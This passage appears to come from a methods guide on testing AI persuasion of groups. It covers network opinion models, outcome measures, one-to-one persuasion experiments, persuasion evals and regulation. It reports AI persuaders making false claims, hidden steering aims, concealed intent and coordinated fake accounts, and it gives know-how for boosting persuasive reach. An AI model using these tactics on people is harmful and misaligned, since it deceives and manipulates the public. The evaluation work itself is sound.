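| Ines up to 0.7 | 0.3, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Jonas down to 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 3 |

The persuader wins the most supporters by making its strongest ally, Jonas, more moderate. Ines then starts listening to Jonas, and he influences Hugo through her. The same plan lowers the group's mean belief, so the best target depends on the outcome measure as well as the model.

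The timing and content of messages matter too. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) models eleven voters whose opinions start evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and who listen only to opinions within 0.15 of their own. A persuader states one opinion per round, which need not be its own, and wants as many voters as possible to end between 0.375 and 0.625. Three voters start there. The best possible result was six voters after six rounds and all eleven after ten. For seven to nine rounds, the researchers could establish only that the best result lay between eight and eleven. They solved the same problem in seconds under DeGroot averaging.

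In the best plans found, the early messages sat exactly at the edge of a chosen voter's range, at the position closest to the goal that the voter would still listen to. No simple rule predicted which voter to choose. More rounds didn't always help. In one randomly generated case, the persuader could win five voters in two rounds but only three voters in three rounds.

Tiny errors can also ruin a plan. One of their early plans appeared to convince ten voters, but recalculating it with exact fractions reduced that to four, because rounding had put some views on the wrong side of a listening limit. Nobody could measure a real person's opinions or listening range that precisely, so a bounded-confidence model is better for checking whether a reference plan is fragile than for producing the plan.

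### One mean shift, several different changes

Suppose a town has 100 residents. The 60 on the west side rate a proposed bypass at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the 40 on the east side rate it at 70. Each of the three campaigns in the table raises the town's mean by 6 points.

| | Mean | Residents above 50 | Standard deviation | Gap between east and west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 52 | 40 | 14.7 | 30 |
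| Ten westerners go from 40 to 100 | 58 | 50 | 19.9 | 20 |
| Everyone moves up 6 points | 58 | 40 | 14.7 | 30 |
| Every easterner goes from 70 to 85 | 58 | 40 | 22.0 | 45 |

The *mean shift* is the average movement towards the target position, minus the average movement in the no-campaign run. It uses everyone's answer and doesn't depend on a cut-off. However, a campaign that wins over opponents can produce the same mean shift as one that makes supporters keener.

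The *share crossing a threshold* is closer to what decides a vote, but it depends heavily on where people start. If the westerners had begun at 45, moving everyone up 6 points would have taken all 60 of them past the threshold. In Hunter and Zaman's calculations, targeting 100 users moved 1,197 past the midpoint in the Brexit network and 403 in the *gilets jaunes* network. They suspect that starting views explain the gap, since 7.4% of the Brexit users they treated as persuadable were already past the midpoint, against 73.7% in the other network. But as a share of the persuadable users who had yet to cross, the figures are about 1.6% for Brexit and 4% for the *gilets jaunes*, which reverses the ranking. The test should therefore fix the denominator as well as the threshold. Greedy selection also has no performance guarantee for the threshold count, so the count is a weaker basis for a computed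 reference.

The *spread of views* is usually the variance, or its square root, the standard deviation. It shows whether people's views have moved closer together or further apart. Simulated groups often converge without a campaign, so this measure needs the no-campaign comparison too. The *gap between communities* can move in the opposite direction from the spread. When ten westerners convert, the town's variance rises from 216 to 396, but the part due to the difference between east and west falls from 216 to 96. The remaining 300 is new disagreement within the west. Nasim and Fay split the variance in this way, which is more informative than either figure alone.

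*Persistence* is how much of the effect remains after the campaign stops. Nasim and Fay measure it by taking the lead over the no-campaign run after eight quiet rounds and dividing it by the lead when the campaign ended. This ratio is unstable when the lead at the end of the campaign is small. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 gives the same 50% persistence as a fall from 0.4 to 0.2, but measurement error could produce the smaller fall. Nasim and Fay also give conflicting accounts of persistence. In the main text, they report that the effect did not move back towards zero on any of the eight topics during the quiet rounds, but in the appendix they describe short-lived gains for the side arguing that genetically modified foods and 5G are harmful. It is safer to report the lead at both times, with intervals, and to treat the ratio as a supplement.

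The Friedkin–Johnsen model may explain why some effects fade. In the model, final views depend on people's anchors, so a message that changes someone's current view but not their anchor has no lasting effect. Nasim and Fay also ran a numerical version of their simulation, in which each agent gave its starting view a weight of 0.3 in every round. Under that rule, each quiet round removes about 30% of a campaign's effect, leaving about 6% after eight rounds. Their results likewise showed almost no remaining effect. Measurements taken at the end of a campaign can't show whether it moved anchors or only current views.

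### What to settle before the first message

The designer should first write down the exact belief statement. "The council should build the northern bypass" is a view about policy, while "the northern bypass would shorten journeys" is a factual claim, and a campaign could shift belief in one without shifting belief in the other. The statement should contain a single claim, and its wording should stay the same in every round and in the no-campaign run.

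The scale needs enough points to register partial movement in both directions. A scale from 0 to 100, labelled at both ends and the midpoint, would work, as would Cau and colleagues' seven-point scale. Opening views should leave room to move, since people who already score 95 out of 100 can hardly become more favourable. The designer should also define any threshold or communities before the campaign. If the designer sorts people into communities by their final views, the communities' views will differ whatever the campaign did.

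The designer needs to measure the group's beliefs at least three times: before the campaign, when it ends, and after a quiet period. The length of the quiet period should depend on how long the belief has to last, for example until a vote. The designer should measure at the same times in the no-campaign run. They should also treat missing answers the same way in both runs, because people with strong views may be more willing to reply.

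The best primary outcome for most tests is the mean shift in privately reported belief after the quiet period, relative to the no-campaign run. It captures partial movement and reversal, and how to maximise it is well understood under both the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models. The share past a threshold should be primary only if the test concerns a decision with a real threshold, such as a referendum. The designer should treat the other measures as secondary and report them all, whatever they show. With five outcomes and several time points, a tester who chose the primary outcome after seeing the results could make almost any campaign look effective.

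## Measuring the AI's direct effect on one person

The network models start with some people already persuaded, but a directed AI system has to persuade those first people with its own arguments. Experiments that pair one AI system with one person measure how well it persuades.

### The standard design

A participant rates her agreement with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assign her at random either to a conversation with an AI system that argues for a set position or to a control condition, such as a chat about something unrelated. Afterwards she rates the statement again, and in some studies she rates it a third time weeks later.

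The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If both groups start at 52, and the persuaded group ends at 62 while the control group ends at 53, the effect is 9 points, not 10, because the control group also rose by 1. The control group is the baseline here, as a no-campaign run is for a whole population.

A control group is especially important when the AI always argues against the participant's first answer. Some people give a low rating by accident or on a whim, and they tend to give a higher one when asked again. In a before-and-after comparison, that change would look like an effect of the AI.

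### The largest experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes, persuaded people more than written messages did. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more.

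The researchers then varied the system to find out what made it more persuasive. The effects in the next table are in addition to average shifts of roughly 7 to 11 points.

| Change to the system | Extra shift (points) |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
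| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The first row compares two versions of one model that the researchers believe are about the same size, so the gain probably comes from *post-training*, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. The *reward model* is a second model that predicts how much each possible reply will change the participant's belief. At every turn, the system drafts at least twelve replies and sends the one with the highest prediction. With a reward model, a small open-source model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A test result therefore applies to the whole system, including its instructions and any extra software, rather than to the model alone.

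Personalisation added little. If the same argument works about equally well on most people, a system gains more from choosing whom to talk to than from tailoring what it tells them. But the researchers gave the models only survey answers and basic demographic facts. A system that has read a group's conversations for weeks would have much more information about its members.

The most persuasive conversations were dense with factual claims, and many of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive, because telling another model to make things up didn't make it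 more convincing. More likely, a model that makes more claims runs out of true ones. Either way, a test that records only belief change will tend to favour less accurate systems, so tests should also record accuracy.

Combining the most effective settings gave an estimated shift of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. In those conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

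A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial effect. A shift of 9 points would therefore shrink to between 3 and 4 points. One follow-up can't show whether the remaining effect lasts. If the effect keeps fading at the same rate, about 16% of it will remain after two months, but if it has levelled off, about 40% will.

### Comparison with campaign advertisements

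A shift of 9 points is hard to judge without knowing what ordinary campaigning achieves. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI conversations with real campaign videos in an experiment on 12,988 people in August 2025. It measured how many more people took the persuader's side after a conversation or video than in a group that saw no political message.

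| Position argued for | AI conversation (standard error) | Campaign video (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower college fees for immigrants without legal status | 20.3 points (0.9) | 13.5 points (1.3) |
| No rise in the minimum wage to $15 | 13.6 points (0.7) | 5.9 points (0.8) |

The first row is the stronger comparison because the researchers assigned people at random to the conversation or the video. In the minimum-wage group, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used a 9.7-point result from an earlier experiment, which they adjusted to 5.9 for differences between the participants. The effect of the AI conversations was larger than even the unadjusted figure.

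However, this compares formats as much as persuaders. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the AI. A human canvasser given the same time might have matched the AI. The result shows that, among people who agree to take part in either, an AI conversation can change more minds than an advertisement. An advertisement may still change more minds across a town, because it can reach people who would never start such a conversation.

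In November 2025 the researchers ran a second experiment on 6,157 people, with newer models that always argued against the participant's existing view. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 14.5%, Gemini 3 13.6% and Grok 4 10.7%, each with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Claude's lead over Grok is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over GPT-5 could be. All four models have since been superseded.

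The best instructions also differed between models. Across both issues, telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points, while the same instruction raised Claude's from 17.4 to 20.3. GPT-5's drop conflicts with the general benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Claude also seemed more persuasive when it argued for a policy (26.2 points) than against one (11.8), although different people heard each side. A tester therefore can't reuse a persuasiveness figure from an earlier study for a new topic, and has to measure it again with the position and instructions that the group test will use.

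### What the average conceals

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief before the conversation, after every message from the AI, and at the end, to see when it moved. They call this method PersuasionTrace. They sorted 84 people into two groups by the pattern of their ratings. One group of 44 barely moved, ending 0.04 closer to the AI's position on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 ended 0.44 closer, after moving further than that early in the conversation and then drifting partway back.

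The average across all 84 is about 0.23, which describes neither group well. The split may be less sharp than it looks, because the sorting method divides people into groups even when their answers vary smoothly. Asking for a rating after each message might also make people think harder about their answers or stick to them. Still, the result is a good reason to report the full range of shifts along with the mean.

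Having a language model estimate the shift from a transcript would be much cheaper. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,035 conversations in which people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some of them, the researchers had given the model a hidden aim, such as steering people towards paid products, and they told participants about it afterwards. Four language models then predicted each person's final rating from the transcripts.

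According to the paper's summary, models systematically underestimate how far people move, but the detailed results are mixed. People moved 3.3 points on average. Given the transcript and each person's first rating, GPT-4o predicted 2.0 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 predicted 3.2, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 predicted 5.5 and 6.1. Predictions for individuals were poor. GPT-4o's typical error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everybody. Newer models may do better, but a tester would have to check their predictions against real answers before relying on them.

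Shen and colleagues also tried several existing methods for detecting manipulative language. The methods' scores had almost no relation to how much people changed their minds, apart from a weak correlation (0.14) for one general rating of persuasiveness.

Simulated people have a similar problem. When Moore and colleagues used a language model to play the person being persuaded, it responded too readily to a naive persuader. Another language model rated how human the belief changes looked, giving the simulated person 65 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people. A version that kept an explicit record of related beliefs and updated them after each message scored 81. That score is a model's rating of resemblance, which is weaker evidence than predicting what particular people will believe.

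### Willingness and the quality of influence

An AI system that changes nobody's mind may be a poor persuader, or it may have refused to try. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures only whether a model tries. The eval prompts the model to argue for 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and serious violence. GPT-4o plays the other person and also judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. Its judgements matched the majority view of three human raters 84% of the time. It was unreliable at grading the strength of an attempt. When the researchers asked models to persuade at one of three strengths, GPT-4o identified the right one in 58% of its own messages and 44% of those from a smaller model.

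All ten models tried to persuade on every harmless topic. On the most harmful topics, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in most cases and Claude 4 Opus in about 30%. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models almost never comply with requests to persuade on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always does. In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments on ordinary policy questions, only one conversation involved a refusal. A test about a local bypass will probably produce few refusals, but the tester should count them and check that the messages argue for the assigned side.

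*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests whether an AI's influence resembles the effect of informed discussion. It uses 65 policy proposals from earlier *deliberative polls*, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts, and researchers compare the group's views before and after. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss the same proposals with one of six models, without telling the models to persuade them.

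Across the proposals, the conversations tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. People who talked to the models about travel instead showed no such pattern. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale, and the conversations did not narrow it (it grew by 0.03 points, which could be chance).

These results are weak evidence about a directed AI system, because instructing a model to win people over may change how it argues. The method could still supplement a group test. If a system moves people towards a position that informed discussion usually moves them away from, the tester has reason to look more closely at how it did so. Agreement with the polls is weaker evidence that the system argued soundly, because a misleading argument can push people in the same direction as a sound one.

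### How developers and regulators treat persuasion

OpenAI used to include persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide which dangerous abilities to test for before release. Its recent models had reached the "medium" risk level for persuasion when it dropped the category in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. These address what people do with a model and don't require anyone to measure how persuasive it is. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting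 the framework in August 2026, after a model came close to its critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets levels of ability that call for extra precautions, and the new level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model was more prone to try to manipulate people, but found no evidence that it was more effective at it, with wide error bars.

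Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider manipulation even if its own framework leaves out persuasion. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian law.

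The code's description of the risk includes influence over large populations, but the experiments available to developers mostly measure one conversation at a time. To estimate the effect on a population from these experiments, a developer needs a model of how beliefs spread, and the experiments provide only part of the information needed for that model.

### From an average shift to an edge probability

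An average shift in belief doesn't determine an *edge probability*, the chance that one person convinces a particular neighbour, because the same average can come from different conversion rates. Suppose every resident in a group rates the bypass at 40 out of 100, and counts as a supporter above 50. An AI system talks to each of them and raises the average by 9 points. If everyone moves by 9, none become supporters. If half move by 18 and the rest don't move, half become supporters. If 80% move by 11.25 and the rest don't move, 80% become supporters.

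Counting people who change sides avoids this problem. Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment comes closest to doing this, because every participant started on the other side and a comparison group showed how many would have switched anyway. On the minimum wage, a conversation had about an 11% to 17% chance of converting an opponent, depending on the model.

Even that figure measures only the AI's effect on the person it contacts. It doesn't show how well that person will persuade her friends, who will hear a shorter, less fluent version of the case from someone they know. In the seven-household building, suppose a system visits Anna and Elsa and convinces each with probability 0.2. If nobody passes the idea on, 0.4 people end up in favour on average. If the idea spreads across each tie with probability 0.1, the average is 0.53, and with probability 0.5 it is 1.21. The same one-to-one result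 can therefore lead to group outcomes that differ threefold.

People can also change their minds without mentioning it to anyone. In Chen, Kalla and Le's study, beliefs shifted more in conversations where the AI suggested actions, such as signing a petition or calling a representative. But the researchers measured opinion as soon as the chat ended, so the results can't show whether anyone followed the suggestions or discussed the subject at home. The AI may also have made more of these suggestions to people who were already being persuaded.

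Participants in these studies are also likely to be more attentive than residents of a town, because they have agreed to take part and are paid for it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could collect their fee after two turns and most stayed much longer, but they had still set time aside for a survey. In a town, many people would ignore the first message. If one resident in twenty accepts a conversation and each moves by 9 points, the average effect on the people contacted is 0.45 points. A group test should therefore count everyone the system tried to reach, including those who never replied.

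The people who can spread a belief furthest may also respond differently from the average participant. A well-connected resident, for example, may have already heard every argument about the bypass. If she is half as easy to persuade as her neighbours, she is the better target only if persuading her would spread the belief to more than twice as many people. An average over strangers recruited online can't show this difference, because it contains no information about who is connected to whom.

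Models of graded belief can use an average shift more directly, by adding it to the contacted person's initial view, but the modeller must then decide how to treat fading. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants spent the month before the follow-up among friends who mostly had not talked to the AI, and some of the fading may be due to those friends' influence. A network model already includes that influence, so also subtracting 60% for fading may count it twice. If a campaign persuades several friends at once, the effect might last longer than it did in the study.

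Comparisons between systems are safer to carry over to the group than absolute effects. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which different treatments' effects on paid online participants correlated strongly with their effects on representative samples. If one system persuades twice as well as another in one-to-one conversations on the test topic, it will probably have the larger direct effect in the group, even if both effects are much smaller there.

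To measure the absolute size of the AI's direct effect, the tester needs a one-to-one experiment on people from the target population, or from a similar group if the conversations would spoil the main test. The experiment should use the same statement and direction of argument as the main test, and report both the average shift and the share of people who change sides. Measuring how much people influence each other requires a separate experiment, in which researchers randomly choose whose friends the AI contacts and then question people it never spoke to.

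## Correcting for what the network model leaves out

In a cascade model, the single probability on a tie combines what the speaker says, whether the listener trusts her, what the listener already believes, and how the listener interprets being told. A single number may be enough to model the spread of vitamin use. But when an AI system writes its own arguments for a disputed claim, each of these factors can change the result, so the tester has to measure them or design the test to control for them.

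### The message and the messenger

In the basic network model, a careful argument and a slogan have the same chance of success. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that the chances differ, since AI systems generally persuaded more people when told to rely on facts.

A constant probability is easiest to defend if most of the messages a competent persuader would send work about equally well. Research on message design has found mostly small average differences between formats, such as one-sided and two-sided arguments. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that chatbots can soften people's political views, but that tailored messages and long conversations seem to do no better than a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues did find an advantage for conversation, so this defence won't hold for every topic.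 The tester can check the test topic with a pilot that tries several of the system's own messages, and one plain standard message, on separate random groups. If the conversion rates are close, one probability is enough. Otherwise, the model needs a probability for each kind of message, and the tester has to record which kind each person received.

The model handles trust between residents better, because each tie can have its own probability. But it leaves out the persuader, and people might discount an argument because it comes from an AI or from someone with a paid interest. So far, labels seem to matter less than one might expect. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status, introducing itself to some people as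 an AI and to others as a human. The conversations moved opinion by an average of 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the difference between the two groups was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.033. This rules out a label effect of more than about a fifth of the total.

Disclosing payment also made little difference in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), where a chatbot promoted certain products. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored product, slightly fewer than without them. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced the figure to 40.7%, a larger drop than disclosure caused. People may object more to a paid political argument than to a paid product recommendation.

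An AI label might even make a message more persuasive. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing arguments when they thought an AI had written them. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) points out that a chatbot in a scientific study may seem neutral. A chatbot from the company that wants to build the bypass would lack that advantage. The test should therefore use the labels people would see in practice and randomly vary how prominent they are.

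### People who don't move and people who push back

Using a single conversion probability for everyone can overstate the effect of repeated contact, whether from the system or from several friends. Suppose a pilot finds that one conversation converts 15% of people. Everyone might have a 15% chance each time, or half the group might have a 30% chance while the other half will never agree. The pilot can't distinguish these cases, but after five conversations with each person, the system would have converted 56% of the group in the first case and 42% in the second. The second case looks more realistic, given that just over half the participants in Moore, Goodman and colleagues' experiment barely moved.

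The linear threshold model lets resistance vary, but it draws a new threshold for each person in every run, so no one is consistently stubborn. The Friedkin–Johnsen model fits better because it gives each person their own susceptibility, which a tester can estimate from repeated ratings.

Opening beliefs are a poor substitute for such an estimate. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that people who disagreed more with the AI at the start moved further in two of its three AI conditions. Each extra point of initial disagreement added about 0.12 points to the shift in one condition and 0.25 in the other. A planner who assumes that no opponent will move could therefore miss some of the largest shifts. This doesn't show that opponents are more open-minded, because they also have more room to move.

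In a cascade model, a failed attempt to persuade someone leaves her view unchanged. But a resident who finds the message insulting may become more opposed to the bypass and try to turn her friends against it. The mean shift already counts such movement as negative, but the test should also report how many people moved away from the message's position and check the views of friends of those who rejected it, because a backlash can spread.

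### What people infer from being told

People who receive a message may also wonder who else has heard it. This matters most for actions that are worthwhile only if others join in, such as a boycott or a switch to a new payment app.

Awaya and Krishna (2024) studied such a case in *Spreading Information via Social Networks* and proved what they call an *irrelevance result*. Under their assumptions, the choice of seed does not affect the best achievable chance that everyone adopts.

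In the model, a planner knows whether a new technology is useful and sends a message only if it is, so anyone who receives the message knows the technology is useful. Recipients forward it to their other neighbours, but each message has a small, independent probability ε of getting lost. Adopting costs c and returns 1 if the technology is useful and everybody adopts, and 0 otherwise. The network has no loops, and the planner contacts one person in each connected part. Everyone knows who these contacts are.

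Frank, Elsa and Greta from the seven-household building form a line with Elsa in the middle. Let ε be 0.1 and c be 0.7, and suppose that anyone who hears nothing thinks the technology is probably useless and doesn't adopt it.

| Whom the planner tells | Expected number who hear | Chance that all three hear |
|---|---|---|
| Frank, at one end | 2.44 | 72.9% |
| Elsa, in the middle | 2.52 | 72.9% |
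| Each of them separately | 2.70 | 72.9% |

Under every method, all three people hear only if three messages arrive, which has probability 0.9³. Someone who hears directly from the planner estimates a 0.9² = 81% chance that the other two have heard as well. That exceeds the cost of 0.7, so she adopts if she expects informed people to do the same. At a cost of 0.85 she would not adopt, and then neither would anyone else, whichever method the planner used. Telling everyone separately informs more people on average but leaves each of them less sure about the others. By contrast, if the message starts with Frank and reaches Greta, she knows that both of the others have it.

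Seeds still matter, because the expected number who hear depends on the seed, as the middle column shows. The theorem concerns the chance that everyone acts, whereas a resident can believe that a bypass would shorten journeys whether or not her neighbours have heard the claim. The theorem's conditions are also rare in practice. Anna, Bert and Carla all talk to one another, which forms a loop, and most campaigns have several seeds.

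Awaya and Krishna show that the result can fail with loops, with several seeds in one connected network, and with a randomly chosen seed. Suppose four people form a square, the planner tells one of them, and adopting costs 0.6. If the person in the opposite corner hears from only one of her two neighbours, she puts the chance that the other neighbour knows at 47% and doesn't adopt. The best achievable chance that everyone adopts is 59%, compared with 66% if the four stand in a line and the planner tells the person at one end. The extra tie makes joint action less likely, which can't happen in the independent cascade model.

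Some field evidence suggests that people care about what others know. Awaya and Krishna cite an experiment in India by George, Gupta and Neggers, in which text messages told voters about candidates' criminal records. The messages shifted vote shares by roughly 3% when they also mentioned that other people were receiving them, and had a negligible effect otherwise. If a test measures votes or protests, researchers should therefore ask people how many of their neighbours they think have heard the case and agree with it. They could also tell a random subset of people, truthfully, that others have received the message.

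People also respond to seeing someone else persuaded. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), an AI persuader talked to a participant and a second AI agent together. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second agent accepted the argument, and less when it resisted. If a directed AI system runs several accounts that appear to convince one another, the tester should treat them all as part of the persuader and exclude them from the count of people persuaded.

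Friends and families may also decide together. *The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Reich, 2026) models groups that adopt jointly if doing so benefits every member. In one example with eight people, four can decide together. If people need more than 30% of their contacts to adopt, the idea stays within that group in a close-knit network but reaches all eight people in a network with stronger ties between the two halves. If they need more than 70%, the group of four still adopts in the close-knit network, but nobody adopts in the network with stronger ties between the halves. For a decision like replacing the boiler, it may be better to contact a whole household or group of friends, so the test should allow the system to address a group together.

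### What survives retelling

People change an argument when they retell it, but in a cascade model the idea stays the same at every step. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025), participants listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on, earning money for conveying it faithfully. Other people heard either the original or the retelling and reported what they believed.

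Retelling removed about 34% of listeners' sensitivity to what the forecast predicted and 91% of their sensitivity to how reliable it was. People who heard the originals changed their beliefs twice as much after a reliable-sounding forecast as after an unreliable-sounding one, while people who heard retellings changed theirs by about the same amount after either. The speakers remembered how reliable the forecast was when asked, but it mostly didn't come to mind while they were talking. When an on-screen reminder told them to mention both the prediction and its reliability, the two losses no longer differed.

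Losing the evidence when a claim is retold could reduce the advantage of an AI system that persuades with good evidence. If Anna tells Bert only that the heat pump will save money, he may find that no more convincing than the same claim originating from a persuader with no evidence. A weak argument could become more convincing when retold, because listeners no longer hear how weak it is.

Carlson, in *Through the grapevine*, also found that political information from a news article changes when people pass it on. If each retelling kept 66% of a claim's force, 44% would remain after two retellings and 29% after three, though losses don't necessarily compound this way. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a short news article through chains of 100 AI agents, each instructed to share the important parts. About nine of the article's 26 details survived, and most of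 the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. When a text contained competing arguments, the strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones dropped out. Human readers found the final versions more credible than the originals, although they recalled fewer facts. These chains all used one model and one instruction, so they are a better guide to how information spreads among AI agents than among people.

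The simplest way to extend the network model is to lower the probability of persuasion with each step away from the system. To estimate the reduction, a tester can have people who talked to the system explain the case to someone who didn't, then measure that person's belief. The main test also needs a record of who heard what from whom. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* recommends tracking this, because watching only the original persuader misses the influence of peers.

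No experiment appears to test directly whether people persuaded by an AI go on to persuade others. In the Stanford experiments, people were more willing to share opposing arguments that they thought an AI had written, but being willing to share an argument is not the same as convincing a friend. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) comes closer. Participants could choose whom to follow, and they tended to follow an AI bot that took the accurate position, along with people whose views were close to the bot's, even though 51% of them reported interacting with a bot, compared with 22% in the control group. An AI system may therefore change who listens to whom, while the basic model keeps ties fixed, so the tester should map the ties before and after the campaign.

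### Ten seeds or all 1,000 members

Choosing seeds matters only when contacts are limited. A company with ten free samples has to pick ten people, but an AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once. Chen, Kalla and colleagues put the computing cost at around $0.05 per conversation. If the system can talk to everyone, every seeding strategy produces the same set of people, so influence maximisation can't be used to compare them.

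This comparison uses invented numbers for a group of 1,000. The system converts 15% of the people it has a real conversation with. A typical convert wins over one other person, directly or through others. Each of the ten best-placed members, if converted, would win over eight, after allowing for overlap.

| Plan | Conversations | Converted by the system | Won over by others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
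| Ten best-placed members, all of whom talk | 10 | 1.5 | 12 | 13.5 |
| All 1,000 members, all of whom talk | 1,000 | 150 | Up to 150 | 150 to 300 |
| All 1,000 members, of whom 1% talk | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| The only 50 members it can reach, all of whom talk | 50 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

If everybody is willing to talk, contacting everybody converts far more people than seeding, which would produce only 90 converts even if all ten seeds agreed. If fewer than 4.5% of members accept a conversation, seeding does better, provided the campaign can secure conversations with all ten seeds, perhaps through personal introductions. If the seeds were as likely as anyone else to ignore the invitation, seeding would convert almost nobody.

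A take-up of 1% is realistic. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran social media advertisements offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the offer wrote at least two messages. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in its Frontier AI Trends Report that long, information-dense conversations were the most persuasive, and that it is uncertain how far people would engage in them outside an experiment. Newer models are more persuasive, but this has little effect on the 99% of people who never start a conversation.

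Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect remains outside a survey. They assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect and the videos only 1% of theirs, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median expert expected the videos to keep about 14%, which would lower their cost to roughly $7 per persuaded voter. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that people's attention is hard to get than that AI persuasion is cheap.

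How many people see a message may also matter more than how persuasive it is. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while few messages are tens of times as persuasive as the average one.

Friends can raise take-up without persuading anyone. *The New Personal Influence* (Anspach, 2017) argues that people may read political news they would otherwise ignore if they see friends discussing it. In the example, if friends' recommendations raised take-up from 1% to 5%, the number of converts would rise from 3 to 15.

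Distrust makes seeds more valuable only if some people distrust the AI more than others. If everyone is equally wary, talking to the ten seeds and talking to all 1,000 people lose the same share of their converts. If the seeds trust the AI as before and everyone else is wary, talking to all 1,000 still produces at least as many converts, because the 1,000 include the ten. But once the AI's success rate with the other 990 falls below about 0.7%, the ten conversations with the seeds produce more converts than the other 990 conversations.

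The test should therefore be run both with a small limit on how many people the system may approach and with no limit. Choosing people well matters under the limit, but without it the result depends mainly on winning attention and on the system's arguments.

### Learning from replies

The basic model fixes all the seeds before the spread starts, but an AI system can wait to see how people respond. *Sequential seeding* is the closest extension. Jankowski, Szymanski and colleagues (2018), in *Probing Limits of Information Spread with Sequential Seeding*, rank everybody in advance, for example by number of ties, and seed the person at the top. When the spread stops, they seed the highest-ranked person who hasn't yet adopted, and repeat this until the seeds run out.

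With the same ranking and the same coin tosses, this method reaches at least as many people as seeding the top k at once. It skips a top-ranked person only if she has already adopted, in which case she convinces the same people anyway, and the saved seed goes to someone who hasn't adopted.

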